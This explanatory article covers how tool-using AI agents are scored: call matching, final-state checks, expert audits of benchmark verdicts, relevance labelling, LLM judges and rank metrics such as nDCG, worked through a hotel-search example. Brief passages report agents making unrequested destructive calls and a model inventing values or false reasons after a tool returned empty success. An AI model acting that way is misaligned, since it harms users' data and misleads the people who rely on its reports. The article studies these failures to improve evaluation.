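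On EgoBench, when the user stated the whole request at once, Gemini-3.1-Pro left the database in the correct state in 52.7% of tasks but passed both tests in only 41.6%. In about 11% of tasks, then, it got the right result without making every reference call. Some of these runs may have completed the task in a valid way that the annotators hadn't written down.

### Checking the final state

A final-state check compares databases instead of calls. The scorer runs the reference calls on one copy of a simulated database, lets the agent work on another, and then compares the two copies. τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench work this way. τ²-bench compares hashes (short codes computed from a database's whole content) and can also check the agent's actions and what it told the user.

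Suppose the Lisbon user had asked the agent to book the hotel it chose. Runs A, B and C would reserve the same hotel and leave identical databases, while run D would reserve a different hotel. A final-state check would pass A, B and C, despite B's unusual call, and fail D. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies such a check to all 507 of its business tasks and requires no particular sequence of calls. The check can also detect side effects, such as a duplicate support ticket or an employee with too many access rights, because these leave records.

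But the Lisbon user asked only for a recommendation, and a search changes nothing in the database. Run D therefore passes, as would an agent that made no calls and invented a hotel. For this reason, 30 of the 507 tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* need a separate yes-or-no check of the agent's final reply.

The Berkeley multi-turn tests deal with part of the problem by checking returned results as well. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *CAREFUL-Bench*, read the checker's source code and describe what it does. The benchmark has 200 conversations, each in four versions, with simulated services such as a file system and a trading account. After each turn, the checker applies two conditions:

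1. The visible state of every service must equal the state that the reference calls produce.
2. Every result that the reference calls returned must appear somewhere among the results the agent has received so far, in any order.

The second condition matters because 532 of the 1,142 reference calls in the basic version of the conversations only read information and change nothing. EvalScope's *BFCL-v3* documentation explains that this condition allows redundant steps, such as listing a directory several times, but that a turn fails if it runs past 20 steps.

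The four hotel runs now score as follows. The first four columns compare calls, and the last two ignore them.

| Run | Precision | Recall | F1 | Strict | Final state only | Berkeley multi-turn rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass | pass |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | pass | fail |
| C | 1/3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | pass | pass |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | pass | pass |

B fails the Berkeley rules because it never received the list that the reference call returns, although its own list is better. Requiring the reference's results brings back some of the dependence on a single route that final-state checks were meant to remove. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) points out that an agent also fails if it finishes part of the work one turn earlier than scripted, because the checker compares the states after every turn. A and D score the same in every column because none of these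 scores takes the answer into account.

Final-state checks also miss harm that leaves no trace, as when an agent deletes a file and then recreates it. According to *Critical-State RL* (2026), the Berkeley checker penalises extra writes but not extra reads. This is true only if the extra write leaves a visible difference. Kovalenko and Redchych replayed the logged runs of 11 open models and failed any run with certain faults, including destructive calls that the reference doesn't make. The ranking hardly changed (rank correlation 0.98), but the leading model lost 14.5 points because of unrequested destructive calls.

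An agent can also lose points for being cautious. The user in the Berkeley conversations is a fixed script that never answers questions. In 322 of the 734 turns in the basic version, the reference solution includes an action such as deleting, sending or paying without asking first, so an agent that stops to ask for permission fails the turn.

Two of the four versions contain a turn on which the agent should ask, because the user has left out a value or a tool is missing. The reference for that turn is empty, and the checker skips it. When Liu and Han added one line to GPT-5.4's input telling it to act and not to ask, its scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points. They found no detectable change in its ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones, which they measured on 223 matched pairs of turns.

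### Fixed histories and the agent's own mistakes

In a full run, an early mistake can spoil everything after it, so it is hard to tell a model that errs often from one that errs once at the start. *CONFETTI* avoids this by scoring each turn on a fixed history. Its 506 examples come from 109 conversations written by people. Each example stops just before a call and gives the model the correct conversation up to that point, including all earlier calls and results. The alternatives are a simulated user, whose mistakes can obscure the agent's performance, and a scripted user, which penalises any departure from the script.

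When a turn needs several calls in a row, *CONFETTI* multiplies their scores, each measured after correct earlier calls:

$$s_{\text{chain}} = \prod_{j=1}^{J} s_j$$

Multiplying the scores of two calls that each score 0.6 gives 0.36. This is sensible for an all-or-nothing score, because a chain is correct only if each call is correct and follows only correct calls. The product doesn't measure what the agent does after a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues note the same limit in their turn-by-turn scoring, where an error in one turn can't carry into a later turn or be repaired there.

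Giving a model a history of correct calls can also inflate its score. Llama 3.1 405B seemed to do better in longer conversations, and *CONFETTI* suggests that the model may have learned from the correct calls earlier in the conversation. In real use, the history would contain the model's own calls, including any mistakes.

Noorain, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents*, measured the difference by running the same chains both ways. Every call in a chain returns a number. The model must pass that number to the next tool, and whether it is even or odd determines which tool is correct. Let $p_t$ be the share of correct calls when the history is correct, and $g_t$ the share when the model works from its own earlier calls. The loss from its own mistakes is

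$$L_t = 1-\frac{g_t}{p_t}$$

The results for llama-3.1-8b-instant, a small model, were these:

| Length of chain | Correct history ($p_t$) | Own history ($g_t$) | Loss ($L_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 0.592 | 0.145 |
| 4 | 0.600 | 0.365 | 0.391 |
| 6 | 0.572 | 0.179 | 0.686 |

The longer history alone reduced this model's accuracy somewhat, as the second column shows, but the model's own errors reduced it much more. A second small model, allam-2-7b, lost 68% at length six. For larger models, the tasks were mostly too easy to show any effect. Qwen3.6-27b made no errors in 298 steps. Llama-3.3-70b-versatile lost 19% at length six, though on only 12 tasks. The figure of roughly 70% therefore describes only two small models on artificial tasks, but it does show that a model can score far higher on fixed histories than it does working alone.

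Part of the loss comes from the scoring rule. After a first error, none of the 869 later calls matched the reference, because the models had no way to match it. Each tool computes its number from constants that the model never sees, so a model that has called the wrong tool can't work out the number it should have received. A model would therefore get the same score whether or not it corrected itself when it could.

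Noorain and colleagues therefore rescored the stored outputs to accept any call that correctly continues from the number the model actually has. Suppose the reference number is 41,307, but after an error the model has 58,212. If the task requires the first tool for even numbers, calling that tool with 58,212 now counts as correct. By this measure, an earlier error made the next call 15% less likely to be correct for llama-3.1-8b-instant and 32% less likely for allam-2-7b, compared with 100% for both under the original rule. The uncertainty is large, with intervals of 2 to 27% and 7 to 50%. The new rule also has a drawback: a run can consist mostly of correct continuations and still end with the wrong number.

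The paper extends its criticism to all exact matching against a fixed reference. Run C suggests a narrower conclusion, that this scoring misses a recovery only when the mistake has left the model unable to make the reference call. In that run, the model's first call failed, but it could still make a call that matched the reference exactly because the user's message still contained the date. How often mistakes rule out the reference call in ordinary tasks is an open question, and Noorain and colleagues suggest looking next at the Berkeley tests and τ-bench.

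### How often experts disagree with the verdict

In the validity audit that Vaghasiya and colleagues published in July 2026, experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of 496 tasks, or 18.5%. They disagreed on 40 tasks (20.0%) from version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard and on 9.8% of the tasks from τ²-bench Retail, the shop part of τ²-bench. Excluding the two benchmarks that use LLM judges, they disagreed on 51 of 312 tasks, or 16.3%.

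The audit looked more closely at 50 Berkeley multi-turn tasks, 25 of which the checker had marked as failed. In 20 of those 25, the final state didn't match the expected one, and in the other five the agent made no call on a turn that needed one. Some mismatches were real failures, such as a missing action. Others came from a difference in punctuation, a field unrelated to the request, or the checker stopping before the agent could correct itself.

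The experts judged 11 of 112 verdicts on τ²-bench Retail to be wrong. Eight of these marked a successful run as a failure, and three marked an unsuccessful run as a pass. The audit describes one example of each error.

In the first case, which the audit lists under Retail although it concerns flights, the user wanted to cancel two reservations and know the total cost of any other upcoming flights. Two other reservations remained, at $402 and $306, and the agent correctly answered $708. The database and all five expected actions were also correct. The run failed because a separate check required the text "1628" in the reply, a total that includes flights the user had asked to cancel.

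In the second case, the user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the user to a human without calling the return tool, which left the database unchanged. This matched the expected database, and no other check required a return, so the run passed. This is the same blind spot as in run D, but this task should have changed something. An unchanged database is the right result when a shop's policy forbids the return, so a final-state check can't distinguish a justified refusal from giving up.

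The rates are less certain than the two cases. Readers can check the $708 case by adding up the fares, but the rates depend on the experts' judgment. The audit also used only one agent per benchmark: Kimi-K2.6 on τ²-bench Retail and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. An agent that takes more unusual routes would probably be wrongly failed more often, so the rates may not carry over to other models, and the gap between Berkeley and τ²-bench may partly reflect the different agents. The samples are small too, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 17% for τ²-bench Retail and from 15% to 26% for Berkeley. Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose their own benchmark in the same paper, which gives them a reason to look hard for faults in the existing ones.

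## Deciding whether the returned results are good

In run A, the agent makes the reference call but the first hotel on the list is useless, while in run B the best hotel comes first even though the call doesn't match the reference. The data behind the `quiet` parameter may explain this. If hotel owners set it themselves, `quiet=true` is weak evidence that a hotel is quiet, while a free-text search for "quiet street" finds descriptions that mention one.

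Both lists contain the same three relevant hotels, so a score that only counts relevant items gives each list three out of five. A score that gives less weight to lower positions would be higher for B's list. For either score, a person or a program has to label the relevance of every hotel on the list.

### Where relevance labels come from

The most trusted labels come from people who read each item and decide whether it answers the request, but this is slow. For *BrowseComp-Plus*, a benchmark of hard research questions, Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 14 students check the evidence for 1,005 questions, of which only 830 passed. The work took over 400 hours, or about 24 minutes per question, even though OpenAI's o3 model had already proposed documents for each one.

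When the students checked samples of each other's work, they agreed a little over 80% of the time. Such disagreement is the typical weakness of human labels, since people differ on questions such as whether a street is quiet. It affects comparisons between systems less. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites a well-known finding by Ellen Voorhees that individual assessors often disagree, but results stay fairly stable when a different set of qualified assessors supplies the labels.

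Nobody can read a whole catalogue for every request, so evaluators often use pooling. They run several search systems, merge the top results of each, and ask people to judge only the merged pool. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), an overview of a large evaluation of search systems for COVID-19 research, explains that pooling works better than random sampling because relevant documents are so rare that a random sample small enough for people to judge would be expected to contain none.

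Pooling requires more judgments as the number of systems and the depth of the pool grow. Its typical error is missing good items that none of the pooled systems ranked highly. A pool of the top two hotels from run A would contain neither of the two best hotels, and adding the top two from run B would bring in both. The choice of systems can also favour later systems of the same kind. *LLMs Can Patch Up Missing Relevance Judgments in Evaluation* (2024) notes, for example, that if a pool is built only from systems that use BM25, a standard word-matching method, other BM25 systems will probably score higher on it.

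LLM judges are faster and cheaper than people, including crowd workers, according to *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026). When they err, they usually rate too high. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues gave four small open models passages that people had already labelled. With yes-or-no labels, the models rated 19 to 45% of passages higher than people had, and only 2 to 11% lower. Their average confidence was above 95% whether they were right or wrong, so it can't be used to pick out the errors. Shortening a passage without changing its meaning also tended to lower its label.

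Larger models may be less lenient judges. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, gave LLM judges lists of search results taken from a different conversation, which should almost never contain the answer. Qwen3-14B accepted none of the 858 lists, and phi-4, a model of similar size, accepted 4%. Four smaller models accepted 7% to 31%. This test is easy to run before relying on a judge, but it doesn't show whether the judge is also too lenient with documents on the right topic.

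How much the generosity matters depends on what the labels are used for. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises a large comparison in which LLM labels ranked whole systems much as the reference labels did, but agreed with them less on individual topics. *NormasTCU* (2026) finds LLM labels usable for comparing systems by scores that depend on the order of the results, but inadequate for scores that only count the relevant items in the first ten. LLM labels are therefore better suited to choosing between two hotel search services than to deciding whether run A's list was good.

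Some requests state conditions that a program can check. For the Lisbon request, it can check each hotel's city, free dates and price with very little computation, provided that the catalogue records them correctly. Quietness is harder to check because it may appear only in a description. In *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification*, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde (2026) use a program to check what shopping agents tell customers about prices and stock, and an LLM judge to check what they say against the product descriptions. In one conversation, an agent called some liquorice "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue described it as chewy.

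When evaluators check results against stated conditions, their typical error is to pass items that meet every condition but fail an unstated one, such as a hotel under renovation. Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde use a stricter test for searches, which can reject good results. Each simulated customer wants particular products from a hidden list, and a search succeeds only if it returns one of them, so an equally good substitute doesn't count. When the items to find are AI agents, evaluators can also run the candidates to see which ones work, as in *AgentSearchBench* (2026).

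### Items that nobody judged

Most measures treat an item without a label as irrelevant. Suppose an old hotel service returns five hotels, all judged, of which three are relevant. A new service also returns five, but only two have labels, both relevant. *Assessing Efficiency-Effectiveness Tradeoffs in Multi-Stage Retrieval Systems Without Using Relevance Judgments* (2015) describes three ways to handle the other three:

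- Count them as irrelevant. The new service gets 2/5, or 0.4, and loses to the old one's 0.6.
- Remove them from the list. The new service gets 2/2, or 1, and wins, even if all three are terrible.
- Report the range of possible scores, here 0.4 to 1. This is honest but doesn't say which service is better.

The first is the most common, and it penalises a system for finding good items that the pooled systems missed. Each of these items scores zero and takes a position that a known good item could have filled.

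*Rank1* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with a model that reasons about each passage before reordering search results. On a test collection from 2019, assessors had judged 96.1% of the top-ten passages from an older model, RankLLaMA-13B, but only 81.9% of those from Rank1-32B. The scores below are nDCG@10, which is shown here on a scale of 0 to 100 and gives more credit to relevant items near the top.

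| Model | Original labels | After new labelling |
|---|---|---|
| RankLLaMA-13B | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Rank1-32B | 66.0 | 80.1 |

For a smaller version, Rank1-14B, 86.8% of the unjudged passages were relevant. Weller and colleagues did the new labelling themselves, so they could have favoured their own model. They also rechecked existing labels where a model seemed wrong, so missing labels may not explain the whole 14-point rise.

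The damage is smaller when the original pool was deep and varied. For *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022), people judged the top 50 results on TREC-8, a much older collection, from five new systems and 52 earlier ones that had not contributed to the pool. They found 158 additional relevant documents in total, and none for 18 of the topics.

Bad labels matter even more when the scorer uses them to decide whether an agent should have answered. Under one convenient rule, the agent should have said it couldn't answer if none of the returned documents has a positive label. Kochergin and Konovalov tested this rule on 858 questions from RECOR, a benchmark of conversations, with four search methods that each returned five documents. An LLM judge decided whether the documents contained the answer.

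| Search method | nDCG@10 (0 to 1) | Lists with no positive label | Share of those lists that held the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word matching on the latest message | 0.18 | 72% | 28% |
| Word matching on the whole conversation | 0.44 | 35% | 45% |
| Word matching with queries expanded by an LLM | 0.55 | 23% | 68% |
| The same, plus matching by meaning | 0.59 | 18% | 72% |

With the best search method, then, the rule is wrong about most of the lists it applies to. For example, one question was why glucose meters don't pick up other sugars. A returned document explained that the meter's enzyme reacts only with D-glucose, but the benchmark labelled this document negative. An agent would therefore lose credit for answering correctly from it and gain credit for refusing to answer.

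The result is not just due to the judge being generous. A small model answered 62 to 67% of the questions correctly when given the lists in the last column for the first three search methods, compared with 1% when it had no documents. The problem was smaller on MTRAG, a human-labeled benchmark, where the share of such lists that held the answer rose from 23% with the weakest search methods to about 40% with the strongest.

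The obvious remedy is to judge the unlabelled items in every new system's top results before comparing scores. An LLM judge makes this practical, but a lenient one would bias the comparison towards the new system instead, because that system usually has the most unlabelled items.

### Checking the content while building a test

Returned results also matter when building a test, because its reference calls must work. For PluginEval, Xu and colleagues had several models propose calls for each request. A program checked each proposal against the schema, an LLM evaluator scored its arguments, and the pipeline then ran the call. A second evaluator scored whether the response met the user's request. The proposal with the highest weighted sum of the two scores became the reference call if that sum reached a threshold.

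Removing the check of returned content raised the false-positive rate, the share of bad annotations that the pipeline accepted, from 0 to 78%. The calls in these annotations fitted their schemas and ran without errors but returned irrelevant results.

This figure describes how the test was built, not how often any of the five tested models makes a bad call. It shows why a benchmark shouldn't use a call as a reference just because it runs: agents would lose marks for not copying the mistakes in those calls. Three people reviewed 300 items from the finished benchmark and each found between 3 and 4% of them invalid, so the zero doesn't prove that the references are perfect.

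### Dividing the blame between agent and tool

A poor list of results can come from a poor call, a poor search service, or a catalogue that contains nothing better. The Agent GPA (Goal-Plan-Action) framework in *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) leaves the quality of the tool itself, including the relevance of search results, to a separate evaluation because the agent doesn't control it. The framework uses a different LLM judge for each aspect of the agent's work. The *Tool Selection* judge checks whether the agent chose the most suitable tool for each subtask. The *Tool Calling* judge checks whether the arguments were valid in form and meaning, whether the tool's preconditions were met, and whether the agent interpreted the output faithfully.

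By these definitions, run A's agent did nothing wrong, and the search service is responsible for the order of the list. Run C's malformed date is a Tool Calling fault. Run D's answer probably is too, because the agent had a list with three suitable hotels and recommended one that didn't fit.

Run B used the same service and catalogue as run A but got a better list, so the agent has some control over the relevance of the results. To measure how much, an evaluator has to change one component at a time. Runs A and B show the effect of the call, because they sent different calls to the same service. Sending the same call to a different service would show the effect of the service. This works best for an agent's first call, since later calls may depend on what the first returned.

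Neither comparison is reliable if the catalogue changes in the meantime. An agent tested on live web search this month may find pages that did not exist last month. Chen and colleagues therefore built BrowseComp-Plus on a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents, so they could change the search tool while keeping the agent the same.

Some tool faults don't show up in the agent's record. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes an archive search whose output read "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 matched, because the tool could return only 20. The output gave no sign that there were more, so a scorer comparing the agent's answer with the returned text would find nothing wrong. In 1,200 test runs, adding the missing information to tool results reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points, depending on the kind of claim. A scorer who sees an agent understate a total should read the tool's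 output before blaming the model.

### Empty results

An empty list is sometimes the right answer. If no quiet hotel in Lisbon has a room for under 150 euros, returning nothing is better than returning five noisy ones. Precision and recall are both undefined in this case, because precision divides by the number of returned items and recall by the number of relevant ones, and both numbers are zero. The evaluator has to set a rule, such as full marks for an empty list when nothing is relevant.

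If suitable hotels exist, an empty list is a failure, often caused by a query that was too narrow. The agent may have written `max_price=15` or added a phrase that no hotel description contains. Repeating the search with one condition removed at a time shows which condition excluded the hotels. If the reference call also returns nothing, the service is more likely to be at fault.

In their shopping study, Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde avoid the ambiguity by putting every product that a simulated customer wants in the catalogue. An agent that reports no match has therefore failed to find something that was there. The study keeps two counts:

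- The *empty-search rate* is the share of all searches that run without an error and return nothing.
- The *bad-search rate* covers only searches made while a product that the customer has asked for is still missing from the cart. A search is bad if it fails with an error, returns nothing, or returns none of the missing products.

A clean search that returns nothing always counts towards the empty-search rate, but it counts towards the bad-search rate only if the customer was still waiting for something. All eight agents had an empty-search rate of zero, while their bad-search rates ranged from 29 to 43%. The search tool ranks products by similarity and returned candidates for every query, so the empty-search rate couldn't show whether the results were useful. The study also includes ten separate requests for products that the catalogue lacks. It doesn't count those missing products as shopping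 failures, and it records whether the agent admitted that nothing matched.

Many search tools return their nearest matches even when nothing fits. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the pages that answered each question from a search index, then compared the effect of returning the usual irrelevant results with that of returning an empty list. On one set of 257 questions, Qwen3-8B reported the answer as unknown 15% of the time with irrelevant results and 86% of the time with an empty list. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the empty list raised the rate only from 16% to 25%, but the rate reached 70% when the tool also explained the problem and suggested trying another query or answering "unknown". Whether an agent reports that it found nothing can therefore depend heavily on what the tool returned.

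An empty list can also hide a fault in the tool. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Flash tool results that lacked the value the user wanted. When the tool reported an error, the model never made up a value or a false reason for not giving one. When the tool reported success but returned no data, the model did one or the other in 7 of 86 cases (8.1%). A model may treat missing data as "none", and a scorer who sees only the empty list can make the same mistake.

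## Rank-discounted scores for a returned list

Relevance labels turn a returned list into a row of grades, such as [0, 1, 0, 3, 2] for run A. A list measure reduces that row to one number. The simplest measures depend only on whether relevant items were returned, and more elaborate ones also account for the rank and grade of those items.

Run C made two successful searches, and its scores below are for the last list, [3, 2, 1, 0, 0]. Run D returned the same list as run A, so it gets the same scores, even though it recommended the wrong hotel.

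### From success at 1 to average precision

The simplest measures need only yes-or-no labels. Let $rel_i$ be 1 if the hotel at position $i$ has a grade of at least 1, and 0 otherwise. Let $R$ be the number of relevant hotels in the whole catalogue; here $R = 3$.

*Success at 1* is $rel_1$: the first item is relevant or it isn't. *Precision@k* and *recall@k* both count the relevant items in the first $k$ positions, but divide by different totals:

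$$\text{precision@}k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i,\qquad \text{recall@}k=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k} rel_i$$

*Reciprocal rank* is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant item, or 0 if no item is relevant. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of this score over many requests. The question-answering tests at TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, used mean reciprocal rank before 2002 and success at 1 afterwards, according to *Learning to Rank with Nonsmooth Cost Functions* (Burges, Ragno and Le, 2006).

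*Average precision* takes the precision at the position of each relevant item and averages these values over all relevant items:

$$\text{AP}=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i} rel_i\cdot\text{precision@}i$$

The relevant hotels in A's list are second, fourth and fifth. The precisions at those ranks are 1/2, 2/4 and 3/5, and their average is 0.53. A relevant hotel that the service never returned would add nothing to the sum but would still count in $R$.

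| Measure | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Precision@3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Precision@5 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recall@5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reciprocal rank | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Average precision | 0.53 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

Precision@5 and recall@5 only count relevant hotels, so they are the same for all three lists. Reciprocal rank separates A from the others, but A's 0.50 comes from a grade-1 hotel in second place and is unaffected by the best hotel, in fourth. Average precision puts the lists in the expected order but ignores grades, so reversing C's three relevant hotels to give [1, 2, 3, 0, 0] would leave C's score at 1.00.

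Yes-or-no relevance labels can hide large differences in the quality of search results. *Cumulated Gain-Based Evaluation of IR Techniques* (Järvelin and Kekäläinen, 2002) used graded labels for 20 TREC topics. Of the 1,182 relevant documents, 20% were highly relevant and 49% were only marginally relevant. With yes-or-no labels, a search system that is good at finding the highly relevant documents gets no more credit than one that is good at finding the marginal ones.

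### Building nDCG

Järvelin and Kekäläinen proposed a measure that gives more credit for better documents and less for documents lower in the list. The version commonly used today has four steps.

First, each grade $g$ is converted into a *gain* of $2^g-1$. Grades 0, 1, 2 and 3 become gains of 0, 1, 3 and 7, so one excellent hotel counts as much as seven barely relevant ones.

Second, multiply each gain by a *discount* of $1/\log_2(i+1)$, where $i$ is the position. The added 1 avoids dividing by zero at the top of the list, since $\log_2 1=0$. For A's list:

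| Position | Grade | Gain | Discount | Gain × discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.631 | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.431 | 3.015 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.387 | 1.161 |

Third, add up the last column. The sum is the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

$$\text{DCG@}k=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{2^{g_i}-1}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

A's DCG@5 is 4.81 and B's is 9.32. These numbers mean little alone, because the highest possible DCG depends on how many good hotels exist.

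The fourth step therefore divides by the DCG of the ideal list, which has all known relevant hotels in order from best to worst. Here the ideal list is [3, 2, 1, 0, 0], with a DCG of 7 + 3 × 0.631 + 1 × 0.5 = 9.39. The result is normalised DCG:

$$\text{nDCG@}k=\frac{\text{DCG@}k}{\text{ideal DCG@}k}$$

A scores 4.81/9.39 = 0.51, B scores 0.99, and C, whose list is the ideal one, scores 1.00. The reversed list [1, 2, 3, 0, 0], which has the same average precision as C's, scores 0.68.

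An nDCG of 0.51 is close to the lowest score these five hotels can get. The worst order, [0, 0, 1, 2, 3], scores 0.48, and a random shuffle scores 0.69 on average. The minimum is this high because the service returned every relevant hotel, and even a hotel in fifth position keeps 39% of its gain. Anyone reporting nDCG for short lists should also give the average score of a random shuffle.

### How the choices move the score

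Järvelin and Kekäläinen used the grades themselves, or other weights that the evaluator picks, as gains instead of $2^g-1$. They divided by the logarithm of the position instead of $\log_2(i+1)$, starting at the position equal to the logarithm's base. With base 2, positions 1 and 2 both count in full, so [2, 3, 1, 0, 0] scores the same as the ideal list, while the usual formula gives it 0.84. A's list scores 0.60 under the original formula with grades as gains. A paper that cites the 2002 article for its nDCG may have used a different formula, so the paper or its code has to give the one it used.

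In the table below, each row changes one thing in the usual formula.

| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gain equal to the grade | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Yes-or-no labels | 0.68 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Gains of 1, 10 and 100 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Discount of 1/position | 0.32 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Cutoff at 3 instead of 5 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| A fourth relevant hotel, grade 3, never returned | 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

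**Gain.** Flatter gains help A because its first relevant hotel is the weakest. Järvelin and Kekäläinen call the choice of gain values "inherently quite arbitrary" and recommend trying several, from flat to steep. When they rescored five TREC-7 search systems with gains of 1, 10 and 100 instead of yes-or-no labels, the gap between the two best systems grew from 0.004 to 0.032, and one of the three weaker systems overtook another.

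**Discount.** Dividing by the position is a much steeper discount, which Järvelin and Kekäläinen rejected as too harsh on readers who are willing to look further. They adjust the steepness through the base of the logarithm, using base 2 for an impatient reader and base 10 for a patient one. The base affects the score only because their discount starts at the position equal to the base. With base 10, nothing in the first ten positions loses any gain, so all three hotel lists would score 1.00. In today's formula, the base cancels in the division that produces nDCG, so the cutoff is the only setting for patience.

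Discounting by rank can change which system wins. Among the TREC-7 systems, scored with yes-or-no labels, one system led another by 0.343 to 0.318 without a discount but trailed it by 0.331 to 0.335 with a base-2 discount.

**Ideal list.** Suppose the catalogue holds a fourth suitable hotel, also of grade 3, that no search returned. The ideal list is then [3, 3, 2, 1, 0], its DCG is 13.35, and C's score falls from 1.00 to 0.70, although its list has not changed. Some programs build the ideal list only from the items that the service returned. C would then keep its 1.00, and the score would not reflect the missing hotel. A service could also score 1.00 by returning a single hotel of grade 1. Järvelin and Kekäläinen insist on using all known relevant documents, and criticise an older measure, the sliding ratio, for using only those retrieved. Even then, the ideal list omits any good hotel that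 nobody has labelled.

### Cutoffs, ties, short lists and empty cases

The cutoff $k$ should match how far down the list the reader is likely to look. Lowering it from 5 to 3 reduces A's score from 0.51 to 0.07, because the two best hotels are no longer counted. Unlike recall@k, which never falls as $k$ grows, nDCG@k can rise or fall. B scores 1.00 at a cutoff of 2, 0.95 at 3 and 0.99 at 5.

The choice of cutoff also affects published comparisons. *Enhancing Tool Retrieval with Iterative Feedback from Large Language Models* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests a method for finding suitable tools for a request. In one setting, the method improved on the best earlier one by 30% in nDCG@1, from 68.2 to 89.0 out of 100, but by only 10% in nDCG@3. On another dataset, UltraTools, it scored higher at a cutoff of 1 (49.3 against 48.2) but slightly lower at 3 (47.5 against 47.7), so an evaluator who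 chose the cutoff after seeing the results could pick the winner.

*Ties* arise when the search service gives several items the same score and the order among them is accidental. Suppose A's third and fourth hotels, with grades 0 and 3, are tied. As listed, A gets 0.51, and with the two swapped it would get 0.56. Moffat, Bailey and colleagues (2015), in *INST*, go through five treatments:

- Score the list in the order shown.
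- Give every tied item the average of the group's discounts.
- Average the scores over all possible orders.
- Pick one order at random.
- Give every tied item the group's average gain.

For DCG, the second, third and fifth give the same value, which here is an nDCG of 0.54, so an evaluator can use whichever is easiest to program. Moffat and colleagues also warn that trec_eval, a widely used scoring program, sorts tied items by document identifier in reverse, which is repeatable but unrelated to quality. The average is the fairest choice for judging a search service, but an evaluator judging what one agent saw can use the order in which the items were shown.

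*Short lists* need a rule for the empty positions. The list [3, 2] has a precision@5 of 2/5 if the divisor stays at five, and 2/2 if the divisor is the length of the list. nDCG normally counts empty positions as zero gain, which gives this list a score of 0.95. Useless items at the end also have zero gain, so [3, 2, 1] and [3, 2, 1, 0, 0] both score 1.00, as would C's list followed by 95 unsuitable hotels. If irrelevant results cost money, as when an agent is billed for every word it reads, precision should be reported alongside nDCG.

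*Requests with no relevant item* have an ideal DCG of zero, so their nDCG is zero divided by zero. Suppose 10 of 100 requests have no relevant item and the other 90 average 0.80. The overall score is 0.80 if the ten are left out, 0.72 if they count as 0, and 0.82 if they count as 1. None of these figures depends on what the service returned for the ten requests. It is better to leave them out of nDCG, state how many there were, and score them separately.

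### The reader behind the discount

A discount describes a reader who starts at the top, looks at one item after another and may stop at any point. The discount at position $i$ is then the share of readers who get that far. Carterette (2011), in *System Effectiveness, User Models, and User Utility*, worked out which reader the logarithmic discount implies. The share of readers who stop at exactly position $i$ is

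$$P(i)=\frac{1}{\log_2(i+1)}-\frac{1}{\log_2(i+2)}$$

So 37% of readers stop after the first hotel, 13% after the second, 7% after the third, 4% after the fourth and 3% after the fifth. The remaining 36% want to read on. Each reader collects the gain of every hotel they saw, and DCG is the average amount collected.

As Carterette points out, a cutoff amounts to assuming that readers who look beyond the end of the list find nothing further. Run A's cumulative gain after each position is 0, 1, 1, 8 and 11. Multiplying each of these by the share of readers who stop there and adding the results gives 0.89. The other 3.92 of A's DCG, more than four-fifths of the total, comes from the 36% who read all five hotels and look for more.

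*Rank-biased precision* describes a different reader, who moves from each item to the next with a fixed probability $p$. Moffat and Zobel introduced it in *Rank-biased precision for measurement of retrieval effectiveness* (2008). With gains $r_i$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

$$\text{RBP}=(1-p)\sum_{i} p^{\,i-1}\,r_i$$

The average reader looks at $1/(1-p)$ items, which is two for $p=0.5$ and five for $p=0.8$. The factor $(1-p)$ turns the sum into the average gain per item viewed. The two discounts differ most far down the list:

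| Share of readers who reach position | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic discount | 63% | 39% | 29% | 15% |
| RBP, $p=0.5$ | 50% | 6% | 0.2% | almost none |
| RBP, $p=0.8$ | 80% | 41% | 13% | almost none |
| RBP, $p=0.95$ | 95% | 81% | 63% | 0.6% |

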